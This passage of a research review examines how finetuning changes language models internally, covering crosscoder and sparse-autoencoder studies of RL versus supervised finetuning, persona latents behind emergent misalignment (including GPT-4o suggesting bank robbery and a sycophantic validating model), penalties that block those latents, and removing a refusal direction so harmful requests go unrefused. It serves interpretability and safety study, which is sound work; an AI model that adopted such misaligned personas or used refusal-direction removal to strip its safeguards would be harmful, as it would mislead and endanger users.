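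The comparison of a base model with its finetuned version falls between these extremes. Both models process the same text, but training shifts their activations a little, including in ways unrelated to mathematics. Fujisawa and Kondo consider the remaining high-ν latents consistent with this kind of drift. Their two controls show that a norm-based score detects systematic differences between two sets of activations, whatever the source. Stability across seeds does not distinguish between sources, because a difference in the data reappears in every training run on that data.

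### Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on the same problems

Training a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning often improves its answers on other subjects, while supervised finetuning on mathematics can make them worse. To find out why, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B both ways on the same 47,000 problems. For supervised finetuning, they used only worked solutions from a larger Qwen model that had correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. Both methods could change every weight.

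Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning led to very different scores on some tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5% before finetuning, 51.8% after supervised finetuning, and 89.5% after reinforcement learning.

Shi and colleagues first compared each finetuned model with its base in an ordinary two-model crosscoder. Most latents had relative norms near 0.5 after both supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. After supervised finetuning, however, a substantial number were above 0.8, and some were close to 1. After reinforcement learning, very few were near 0 or 1. They found the same contrast in a Llama 3.1 8B model.

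Two separate crosscoders learn different dictionaries, however, so latent 2026 in one has nothing to do with latent 2026 in the other. To put all the models on one scale, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on three models at once, with one value and three decoder vectors for each latent. Their model attribution score is each model's share of the total norm:

MAS_RL = ‖d_RL‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_SFT‖ + ‖d_RL‖)

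Each norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so the scores differ slightly from those based on length. A latent with equal vectors in the base, supervised finetuning (SFT) and RL models scores a third for each. One that both kinds of training strengthened equally and the base model lacks scores 0, 0.5 and 0.5, while one found only in the RL model scores 0, 0 and 1. A two-model crosscoder comparing the RL model with the base would give these last two latents the same relative norm. The three-model crosscoder showed the same pattern as before, with many strongly specialised latents after SFT and far fewer after RL.

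Shi and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, since supervised finetuning trains the model on every step of a solution and reinforcement learning only scores the answer. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The learning rate was 50 times as high for supervised finetuning (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 1 × 10⁻⁶), so the weights may have moved further. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, which resembles the text the supervised model had learned to imitate. Their crosscoders also use the summed penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive to one model. This could inflate the tail for both models, and more so for the one whose activations had changed more.

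Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 latents with the highest relative norms at five training checkpoints. The top 50 stayed largely the same during supervised finetuning and changed almost completely between checkpoints during most of reinforcement learning. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and they warn that latents from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable, so some of the turnover may come from the crosscoders.

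### Features chosen without norms

To find the features behind the broader improvement, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model answered wrongly. They recorded each latent's value at the last token of the question from each model's activations, and averaged the difference between the two models. For each of five question sets on subjects such as common sense and medicine, they kept the latents whose average difference was at least 20% of the largest. In Qwen3-4B, 50 latents met this threshold on all five sets, compared with 16 in Qwen2.5-7B.

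They set these latents to zero in the RL model, and in the base model they raised them to a fixed value of 3. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Questions | Removed, Qwen3-4B | Removed, Qwen2.5-7B | Amplified, Qwen3-4B | Amplified, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
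| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |

The effects also appeared on two question sets that were not used to choose the latents. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, removing the latents lowered both models' scores by about 24 points, and amplifying them raised scores by 23 to 24. On PIQA, which covers everyday physics, removing them lowered scores by 12 to 18 points, and amplifying them raised scores by 28 to 33.

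These numbers come only from questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. The RL model therefore starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so an intervention can only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's. If an intervention damaged the models so badly that they guessed at random among four options, the base model would gain 25 points and the RL model would lose 75. On PIQA, which has two options, random guessing would raise the base model's score by 50 points, well above the gains that Shi and colleagues report.

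Some of the results are harder to explain this way, such as the 55.6-point gain on SciQ, which has four options. To know how much of the rest is specific to these latents, we would need to remove or amplify random latents of similar size on the same questions. Shi and colleagues report no such control, and they give percentages without the number of questions.

Another problem is that Shi and colleagues chose latents using values computed with one model's encoder vector at a time, whereas a crosscoder normally combines the contributions of both. A latent's encoder vectors could give a value of 3 for the RL model and 1 for the base model on identical activations, so the difference of 2 would come from the encoder vectors alone. Such a latent could pass the selection test on every subject, which might partly explain why the five sets overlap, in some cases by more than 80%.

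The base model may also have failed partly because it did not answer in the expected format. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, no better than guessing among the five options, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before any finetuning. A lack of common sense is unlikely to explain such a gap, and Shi and colleagues also conclude that the base model already had the knowledge it needed. If so, the latents may help the model answer in the expected format, much like the latent for tool calls.

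### Where the three results agree

| | Shportko and colleagues | Fujisawa and Kondo | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of norm in selection | Fixed at 1 for the reserved latents | High specificity score required | None |
| Intervention | Amplification | Ablation | Both |
| Control | Shared latents and ordinary crosscoders | Random ablation of matching magnitude | None reported |
| Task | Tool calls | Mathematics | Questions outside mathematics |
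| Sample | 40 prompts | 100 paired items | Questions only the RL model got right |
| Result | Large gain | No detectable specific effect | Large losses and gains |

The first two results are compatible because amplification and ablation test different things. Amplifying a latent can trigger a behaviour that the model normally produces in other ways, much like Che and Li's known-unknown direction in Llama. Amplifying Fujisawa and Kondo's latents might make the model better at mathematics, and ablating the latent for tool calls might change very little. Nobody has reported either test.

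In both the second and third results, few latents were strongly specific to the finetuned model after GRPO training on mathematics. This held whether the crosscoder used a joint or a summed penalty, and whether training changed all the weights or only a LoRA correction. It is the best-supported finding of the three studies, but it describes the distribution of norms, not their link to behaviour.

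The two studies also reach opposite conclusions about whether ablation matters, but Fujisawa and Kondo ablated latents specific to one model, while Shi and colleagues ablated latents that were more active in the RL model. Both could be right if reinforcement learning mainly strengthens features that the base model already has. The influential latents would then have mid-range norms, and a search for high norms would miss them. Alternatively, ablating random latents might have done just as much damage in Shi and colleagues' test, as it did in Fujisawa and Kondo's.

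Shi and colleagues could check the first explanation without training anything new. Their three-model crosscoder gives every latent an attribution score, so they could look up the scores of the 50 and 16 latents they selected and see whether they are near a third or near 1.

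## Existing features that finetuning puts to new use

The argument for searching among latents with high relative decoder norms holds only if the features behind a new behaviour are much stronger in the finetuned model than in the base model. But finetuning can also reuse a feature whose direction already exists in the base model, changing when it is active or how strongly.

Suppose a base model has a "villain" feature that is active on villains' dialogue in novels. After finetuning on bad advice, the feature is also active when the model answers ordinary questions. Imagine that a crosscoder's training text contains 100 tokens where the feature is active in the finetuned model, 90 of them in novels and 10 in answers. Both models have the feature at strength 1 in the novels, but only the finetuned model has it in the answers. If a single latent has the value 1 on all 100 tokens, its best decoder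 lengths are the average strengths, 1 for the finetuned model and 0.9 for the base model:

relative decoder norm = 1 / (1 + 0.9) = 0.526

The feature could be responsible for the bad behaviour and still look shared. Its relative norm would be almost exactly the 0.525 that Kassem and colleagues report for their most extreme latent in one experiment, though other explanations also fit that number. The relative norm depends on the text. If half of the 100 tokens came from answers, it would be 0.667, and if all of them did, it would be 1. A feature that became three times as strong everywhere would have a relative norm of 0.75. Reuse therefore gives a value near 0.5 only when most of the feature's activity is unchanged.

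### The older view of finetuning as a wrapper

The idea that finetuning mostly builds on existing abilities is older than crosscoders. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. In one case, they finetuned a model that could count one letter in a string to count a different letter. In the finetuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could keep its old count and add a constant. They call such an addition a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, often restored the original ability.

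*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box. Models finetuned on mathematics are better at this, but they use mostly the same circuit as the original model. In both studies, the original model already had an ability close to the one that finetuning called for, so the results are weaker evidence about behaviour that seems entirely new.

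### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment seems to be a behaviour that finetuning produces by reusing existing features. After finetuning on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause using an SAE with 2.1 million latents. They had trained the SAE on the pretrained version of GPT-4o, before it became a chat assistant, so the latents stand for things the model already represented long before it saw the bad advice.

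They ran the chat model on 44 prompts before and after finetuning and ranked the latents by how much their values rose on average across the prompts and nine misaligned models. They steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 latents at a fixed strength and kept the 40 with the strongest effects. They then adjusted the strength for each of the 40 so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment.

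The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent. It fires on quotes from morally dubious characters in pretraining text and on chat prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

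Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen the toxic persona latent. They steered the original model with this latent and measured how well the model predicted the finetuning texts. Its predictions improved on every set of bad advice and got worse on almost every set of good advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss just by making this existing feature more active. Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a score contains much less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggested that the training draws on something already in the model.

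Ranked by how much their activity increased, the ten selected latents came 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. Four are in the top 100, so a large increase does make a latent more promising, but none of the nine latents with the largest increases was selected. The search covered only about 0.05% of the dictionary, so we can't tell from it how much the latents with smaller increases matter.

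A larger limitation is that an SAE trained before finetuning has no latents dedicated to directions that finetuning creates. The experiments are good evidence that existing features can produce and suppress emergent misalignment, but they could not have found new features that do the same. Wang and colleagues expected brief, narrow finetuning to leave most of the model's representations intact, and suggest that longer training might require crosscoders.

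### Latents that finetuning weakened

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. Steering misaligned models with some of these latents made the models behave well again. Many of the most effective latents respond to explanations, advice or answers to questions.

The latent whose activity had fallen most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Using it brought both the misalignment and incoherence scores below 1% in every misaligned model. It fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where it is more active than any other latent in the dictionary. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

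Many of the latents that best realigned the finetuned model caused only limited misalignment when subtracted from the original model. OpenAI interprets these latents as protective features and the toxic ones as drivers of misalignment. But the steering may have done more than restore the latents to normal, because at every token it added a vector 40% as long as a typical activation.

A search that looks only for what is stronger in the finetuned model can miss these latents. If finetuning weakens a feature, its relative norm should fall below 0.5, away from the tail that researchers usually examine.

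### Ranking by attribution instead of change

A large change in activity need not affect the answer. For this reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked latents by a form of attribution patching. The method needs only the misaligned model. They chose prompts to which the model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and estimated how much each latent had contributed to each answer:

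δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The result, δ, estimates how much the answer's log probability would fall if the activation along d returned to its average.

For example, suppose (a − ā) · d is 3. If g · d is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one, δ is 0.6 for the bad answer and −0.3 for the good one. The difference is 0.9, so the latent favours the bad answer. A latent with the same rise in activity but a gradient of zero for both answers would score zero.

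Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over 35 pairs of answers from a model finetuned to give inaccurate health information. They then steered with the top 100 latents by attribution and the top 100 by change in activity. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true of a second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

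The same latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", ranked first by attribution in both models, although their problems seem unrelated. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary answers. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list.

Attribution has an advantage for studying reuse because a latent can score highly even if finetuning hardly changed it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report how much their top latents had changed, so it is unclear how often this happens.

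### The same search in open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, but the persona results also hold in models that anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two Gemma models. They finetuned one copy of each model on harmful answers and another on good answers about the same subject. Comparing the two copies cancels out features that respond only to the subject.

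For each subject, they took the 200 latents that were most strengthened in the harmful copy. From these, they chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested things like manipulation, sarcasm or jailbreaks, and steered well-behaved models with them:

| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers, best latent | Misaligned answers after harmful finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
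| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |

The ranges in the last column cover medicine, law and security. Three of the four Llama latents and one of the five Qwen latents had also appeared in an earlier replication that selected latents differently, which makes a chance finding less likely.

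In all four models, the size of a latent's increase was unrelated to the effect of steering with it. But Vetter and colleagues tested only latents with large increases, so a large increase could still be useful for a first selection. As a control, they steered with 50 random latents from the same top 200 in three of the models. This control is better than most in this field because it holds the amount of change roughly constant. On average, steering with a random latent produced at most 0.06% misaligned answers in Llama and Gemma 2 and 0.20% in Qwen. The latents chosen by meaning averaged 2.2%, 4.6% and 3.3%.

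The open models also had latents that work like OpenAI's assistant persona. Restoring a weakened latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama's medical model, and a safety latent reduced them from 20.7% to 2.5% in Qwen's medical model. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the latent that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably restore good behaviour.

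Strengthening a persona feature may not be enough to change how the model behaves as an assistant. Vetter and colleagues finetuned models on the web documents that most activated each of 23 latents, and the latent became more active in 21 cases. But human-written documents never produced misalignment without also making many answers incoherent. Questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same kind of material produced misalignment without this widespread incoherence, with up to 10.4% of answers misaligned in Gemma 3. Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that finetuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role. That would be reuse in the strict sense, since the persona stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes.

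### Blocking the features during training

Steering tests what a feature can do in a finished model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether finetuning still produces misalignment when it can't strengthen the relevant features. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, finetuned on bad financial advice, and chose the latents in three stages:

1. They took the 250 latents whose activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most.
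2. They steered the base model with each latent to see if it caused misalignment, then steered the misaligned model in the opposite direction to see if it removed it. Up to 80 latents went through.
3. They tried each remaining latent at many strengths, allowed at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the best 20.

They then finetuned the base model again with an added penalty. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

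max(0, z_ft − z_base)²

where z_ft and z_base are the latent's values in the two models. If the base value is 1 and the finetuned value is 3, the penalty is 4, and if the finetuned value is 0.5, it is zero. For latents that fall with misalignment, the two values trade places.

At a moderate penalty, misalignment on new prompts fell from 40% to 21%, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. At a much higher penalty, misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when Ustaomeroglu and Qu finetuned on five other kinds of bad advice or insecure code.

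The most useful comparison is between three sets of 20 latents. Blocking 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, blocking the 20 with the largest changes in activity reduced it partly, and blocking the 20 that had passed the causal tests reduced it most. The partial reduction supports the view that large changes in activity are informative but often occur in latents that don't affect misalignment.

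The random set is a weak control because Ustaomeroglu and Qu drew it from the whole dictionary, and the penalty has no effect on latents that finetuning would not have changed. In Vetter and colleagues' models, only 7 to 27% of latents changed. At that rate, a random set of 20 would contain between one and five latents that the penalty could affect. Drawing the 20 latents at random from the first-stage 500 would have been a fairer comparison.

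No single latent accounts for the effect. As Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked more of the 20 latents, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13, but blocking only the last three added to reach 13 had little effect.

Misalignment can also arise without the 20 latents. In one longer training run, it returned in about 32% of answers even though the penalty stayed close to zero, which means the blocked latents were still suppressed. A new search in the same layer found other latents that could steer the behaviour, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. Finetuning seems to rely on the first set unless it is blocked, and then on substitutes. The new search used the same SAE, so it too could only find directions that the SAE covered.

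### Refusal as feature drift

All of these experiments involve short finetuning on narrow data. Chat training is much longer and broader, but Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that it also reuses existing features. They trained SAEs on the pretrained versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by 7 to 8 percentage points. Switching to chat text caused most of this rise, and switching to the chat model added only 2 to 3 points.

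This could simply mean that the two models have similar activations, so Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13 to 17% of tokens where the activations differed most (cosine below 0.9). On these tokens, the SAE's error was 30 to 70% as large as the difference between the models. The SAE therefore captured something specific to the chat model, but some of the remaining error could come from features it doesn't contain. The overlap between the latents active in the two models was only 10 to 50%, as one would expect if chat training changes when existing features fire.

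The causal test was on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses. Galichin and colleagues chose the 64 latents that, in the chat model, responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and combined their decoder vectors to approximate this refusal direction. Removing the combined direction cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, the same as removing the refusal direction itself. Adding the combined direction made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time.

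Galichin and colleagues repeated the procedure with the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the pretrained model. Only five of these were also in the chat model's set. Removing the combined direction of the 64 latents left about 70% of answers safe, and adding it caused almost no refusals. This fits the idea that chat training led the model to use other existing features for refusal. But they measured the chat model at the end of its chat template and the pretrained model at a line break, so some of the difference between the sets could come from the formatting.

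The combined direction also matched the refusal direction only loosely, with a cosine of 0.51, so it accounts for about a quarter (0.51² ≈ 0.26) of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest may include existing features that the method missed, or new ones. The removal test suggests that the quarter the method found matters most for refusing.

### Telling new features from reused ones

The best evidence for new features comes from the chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder for the same pair of models. One of these latents fires on harmful requests and makes the model refuse. Refusal in Gemma therefore appears as a new feature in this study but as a reused one in the other.

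Both can be right. The crosscoder latent is new in the sense that the pretrained model doesn't have it on those tokens, but the same direction could still be active in the pretrained model on other text, such as dialogue in which someone refuses a request.

Neither relative norm nor scaling tests can distinguish a new direction from a new use of an old one. Scaling tests use only the tokens where the latent fires, so in the villain example, a latent that covered only the 10 tokens from answers would have a scaling ratio of zero and would seem entirely new. A low ratio is good evidence of a new use but not of a new direction. To test for a new direction, researchers would have to run the base model on a wide range of text and check whether its activations ever extend far along that direction.

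Angles between decoder vectors are more direct evidence of reuse. If a finetuned-only latent has almost the same direction as a base-only latent, or as a latent in an SAE trained on the base model, the direction is probably not new. A close match is unlikely to be chance, because Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of 65,536 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given vector. A relative norm near 0.5 is weak evidence of reuse unless the latent's two decoder vectors also point the same way, because relative norm ignores direction and, as Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, standard crosscoders favour shared latents.

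If adding a direction to the base model's activations produces the behaviour, as it did for some of Kassem and colleagues' latents, the base model's later layers can already use that direction. A failure to produce it is harder to interpret, because the base model may represent a feature without using it to produce the behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through its reasoning and tries another approach. They ran the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on reasoning texts written by a finetuned version, and calculated a direction from the base model's activations shortly before each change of approach. Adding this direction made the finetuned model backtrack more, but had no such effect on the base model. A direction calculated from the finetuned model's own activations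 was similar (cosine similarity 0.74) and didn't work in the base model either. Finetuning had apparently taught the later layers to respond to a signal that was already there, so steering only the base model would have wrongly suggested that the feature was new.

None of the persona studies used a crosscoder, so the relative norms of the persona latents are unknown, but much of the material needed to find out already exists. Kassem and colleagues trained crosscoders on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B models finetuned on bad advice, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their Llama latents. With a crosscoder and an SAE at the same layer, researchers could measure the angles between the two sets of latents and see whether the crosscoder latents that rank highest by relative norm are existing personas that finetuning put to new use.

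## Which layers carry a finetuned behaviour

In most of the crosscoder and SAE experiments, researchers examined a single layer, usually near the middle, which they had chosen in advance. Whether that was a good choice depends on what they wanted to know, because finetuning may change the model most at one layer, the behaviour may depend on components in another, and an intervention may work best at a third.

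Suppose that finetuning changes only layer 8 of a 24-layer model, so that this layer adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream whenever the text is about cakes. Layer 12 reads this vector and makes the model give a higher oven temperature. If every layer after the eighth makes the difference from the base model 20% longer, its length after layer 24 is 1.2¹⁶, or about 18.5, so a comparison of activations would point to the last layer. But removing the vector prevents the higher temperature only if it is done by layer 11, before layer 12 reads the vector.

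### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that tracing a fact to particular layers can reveal little about which layers to edit to change it. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completes correctly. To trace a fact, they added random noise to the tokens that name its subject, so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the normal outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at one token and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which changes the weights of a single MLP so that the model gives a new answer, and tried it at nine layers.

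Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, though they should have if knowing where a fact sits helps with editing it. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

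There was little variance to explain, though, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. The 94.7% therefore probably reflects mostly one layer where editing fails. The follow-up experiments are more convincing. Hase and colleagues added four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three other editing methods. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much of the variance for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

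Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing measures where the model carries a fact as it runs, whereas editing depends on where new weights can change the answer, which may include layers that had little to do with the fact before.

Those facts came from pretraining and the edits changed weights, so the result doesn't apply directly to steering a finetuned model. But *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) later found a similar gap for steering. In each of the five models it examined, a single direction in the late layers determines whether the model writes a minus sign in a mathematical answer. The same intervention at those layers succeeded 93% of the time in the most steerable model and 4% in the least. The paper attributes the gap partly to other components that write the same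 information and to later layers that restore it.

*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to predict how steering at different strengths would change a model's answers. Knowing where the model held the information added little to the predictions. In three base models, the response to a weak version of the same intervention was a much better predictor. Trying a small intervention at each layer may therefore be more useful than locating the feature first.

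### Where finetuning changes a model most

Researchers often measure change with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run both models on the same set of texts, take one activation per text from a given layer, and subtract the average activation. For each model they then fill a matrix K with the dot products between every pair of texts:

CKA = ⟨K_base, K_ft⟩ / (‖K_base‖ ‖K_ft‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the texts the same way, even if one arrangement is rotated or rescaled. Because of the subtraction, CKA can't detect a shift that is the same for every text, so it would miss much of the trace that Minder and colleagues found after narrow finetuning.

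*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94. The distance between the two versions' average activations, which, unlike CKA, detects a constant shift, also stayed small until the last few layers.

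Zhao, Gong and colleagues also finetuned the models on a separate dataset and measured how much the attention weights changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily from the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it travels back through the network. They didn't measure the MLP weights, which make up most of a layer's weights.

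A location like this can be very reproducible. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen 2.5 0.5B on bad medical advice and found the lowest CKA at the third-to-last of its 24 layers. When they repeated the finetuning with three random seeds, the CKA profiles across layers had a correlation of 0.99, and rewording the prompts made just as little difference. They rightly call the result correlational, because a reproducible location may not be causal. Fujisawa and Kondo's latents were also stable across seeds but had no detectable causal role.

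In the current version of the study, Ciaperoni and colleagues also ran a causal test, replacing the finetuned model's activation at that layer with the original model's at every step of generation. On 93 prompts describing medical emergencies, the share of answers that recommended urgent care rose from 10.8% to 22.6%, compared with 29.0% before finetuning. The same patch at the third layer had no significant effect.

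This result is weaker evidence for the location than it seems. Patching the third-to-last layer leaves only two finetuned layers after it, so the patch should restore much of the original model's output wherever finetuning made its changes. The study makes the same point about patching the last layer. The third layer is an easy comparison because nearly all the finetuned layers come after it. Patching a middle layer would have been a harder test.

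### Where the components for a task are

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared changes in internal representations with causal importance. They finetuned all the weights of GPT-2 small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They used two datasets for each task.

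They measured change mainly through attention. At every token, an attention head distributes weights that sum to 1 over that token and the ones before it, so KL divergence can measure how far finetuning moved the distribution. They averaged the divergence over tokens, texts and heads to get one number per layer.

They measured causal importance with edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient approximation of attribution patching to connections, or edges, such as one from the MLP in layer 5 to a head in layer 9. They made a corrupted copy of each input by masking the words that carry the sentiment, the answer in the passage, or the entire English sentence, depending on the task. An edge's score estimates how much the right answer's lead would change if the edge carried its signal from the corrupted input instead.

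Keeping only the 400 highest-scoring edges and setting the rest to zero preserved at least 90% of the finetuned model's performance. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately, so 400 is about 1.2% of them.

Li and colleagues then added up the scores of the top edges in each layer and found that many layers contributed almost nothing. To compare how concentrated the scores and the attention changes were, they used normalised entropy. If p_l is a layer's share of the total and L is the number of layers,

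H = −Σ p_l log₂ p_l / log₂ L

H is 0 if one layer accounts for the whole total and 1 if all layers have equal shares. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 for the EAP scores and was consistently higher for the attention changes. In a 16-layer model, the EAP values correspond to an even spread over about three to eight layers.

The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest EAP totals. The pattern of attention change differed between models and tasks, but CKA showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers in every model and task. The paper concludes from these results that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance, although it compares the profiles across layers without giving a correlation coefficient.

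Because EAP is only an approximation, they checked the top edges by activation patching. They gave the 400 edges their values from the corrupted input and measured the drop in performance, then did the same with 400 random edges, averaged over 20 draws:

| Drop in performance, top edges / random edges | Sentiment | Questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85% / 61% | 80% / 55% | 80% / 67% |
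| Qwen2 0.5B | 83% / 59% | 82% / 55% | 84% / 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81% / 61% | 86% / 52% | 82% / 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | 81% / 58% | 84% / 52% | 79% / 54% |

The top edges matter more than random ones in every case. But intervening on random edges also did a surprising amount of damage for such a small part of the model, so only the gap of 13 to 38 points is specific to the edges that EAP picked out. The check also doesn't test layers themselves. That would require intervening on a layer that changed a lot but had a low EAP total, and comparing it with a layer that changed little but had a high one.

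Part of the concentration comes from the cut-off at 400, because a layer with hundreds of weak edges gets a total of zero. The attention measure leaves nothing out. The top edges also involve much of the model, including between 80 and 109 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, depending on the dataset. This kind of approximation can also underestimate effects in early layers, as Marks and colleagues found for SAE latents.

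The biggest limitation is that EAP scored the finetuned model on the whole task, which doesn't isolate what finetuning added. A model that translates into French needs components that read English, and those probably date from pretraining. The high-scoring layers could therefore contain mostly old components, while the new behaviour depends on small changes elsewhere. Scoring the same edges before and after finetuning, much as RelIE does for latents, would better isolate those changes.

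One experiment does connect the edges to training. Finetuning on one task usually made a model worse at the others, and more so when the two tasks shared more top edges. When Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared and finetuned the rest, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than with ordinary finetuning in all nine combinations they tried. Changes to the shared components therefore seem to cause some of the harm, but freezing any other part of the model of the same size might also have helped, and they don't report that comparison.

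The study covers three conventional tasks and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether implanted beliefs or emergent misalignment show the same mismatch.

### Swapping and training blocks of layers

According to *Weight Patching* (2026), patching activations between two models finds where information takes effect during a run, while patching weights finds the parameters that information comes from. In the cake example, patching activations at layer 10 would remove the behaviour, even though finetuning changed only layer 8's weights.

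Zhao, Gong and colleagues swapped the weights of whole blocks of layers between the base and instruction-tuned models, in both directions. Middle blocks did slightly better than early or late ones, but the effects were tiny. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences could easily be noise, because the standard error of a single accuracy score is about 0.004 even with all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. MMLU is also a poor test here, because instruction tuning adds little knowledge.

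Restricting finetuning to certain layers made a much bigger difference. They divided each OLMo 2 model into five blocks of layers, added LoRA corrections to only some of the blocks, and kept the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% when they trained only the second block from the input, compared with 28% when they trained every layer. Training the middle three blocks worked best in the 13-billion model, and training the second and third worked best in the 32-billion model. Training only the first or last block generally gave poor results.

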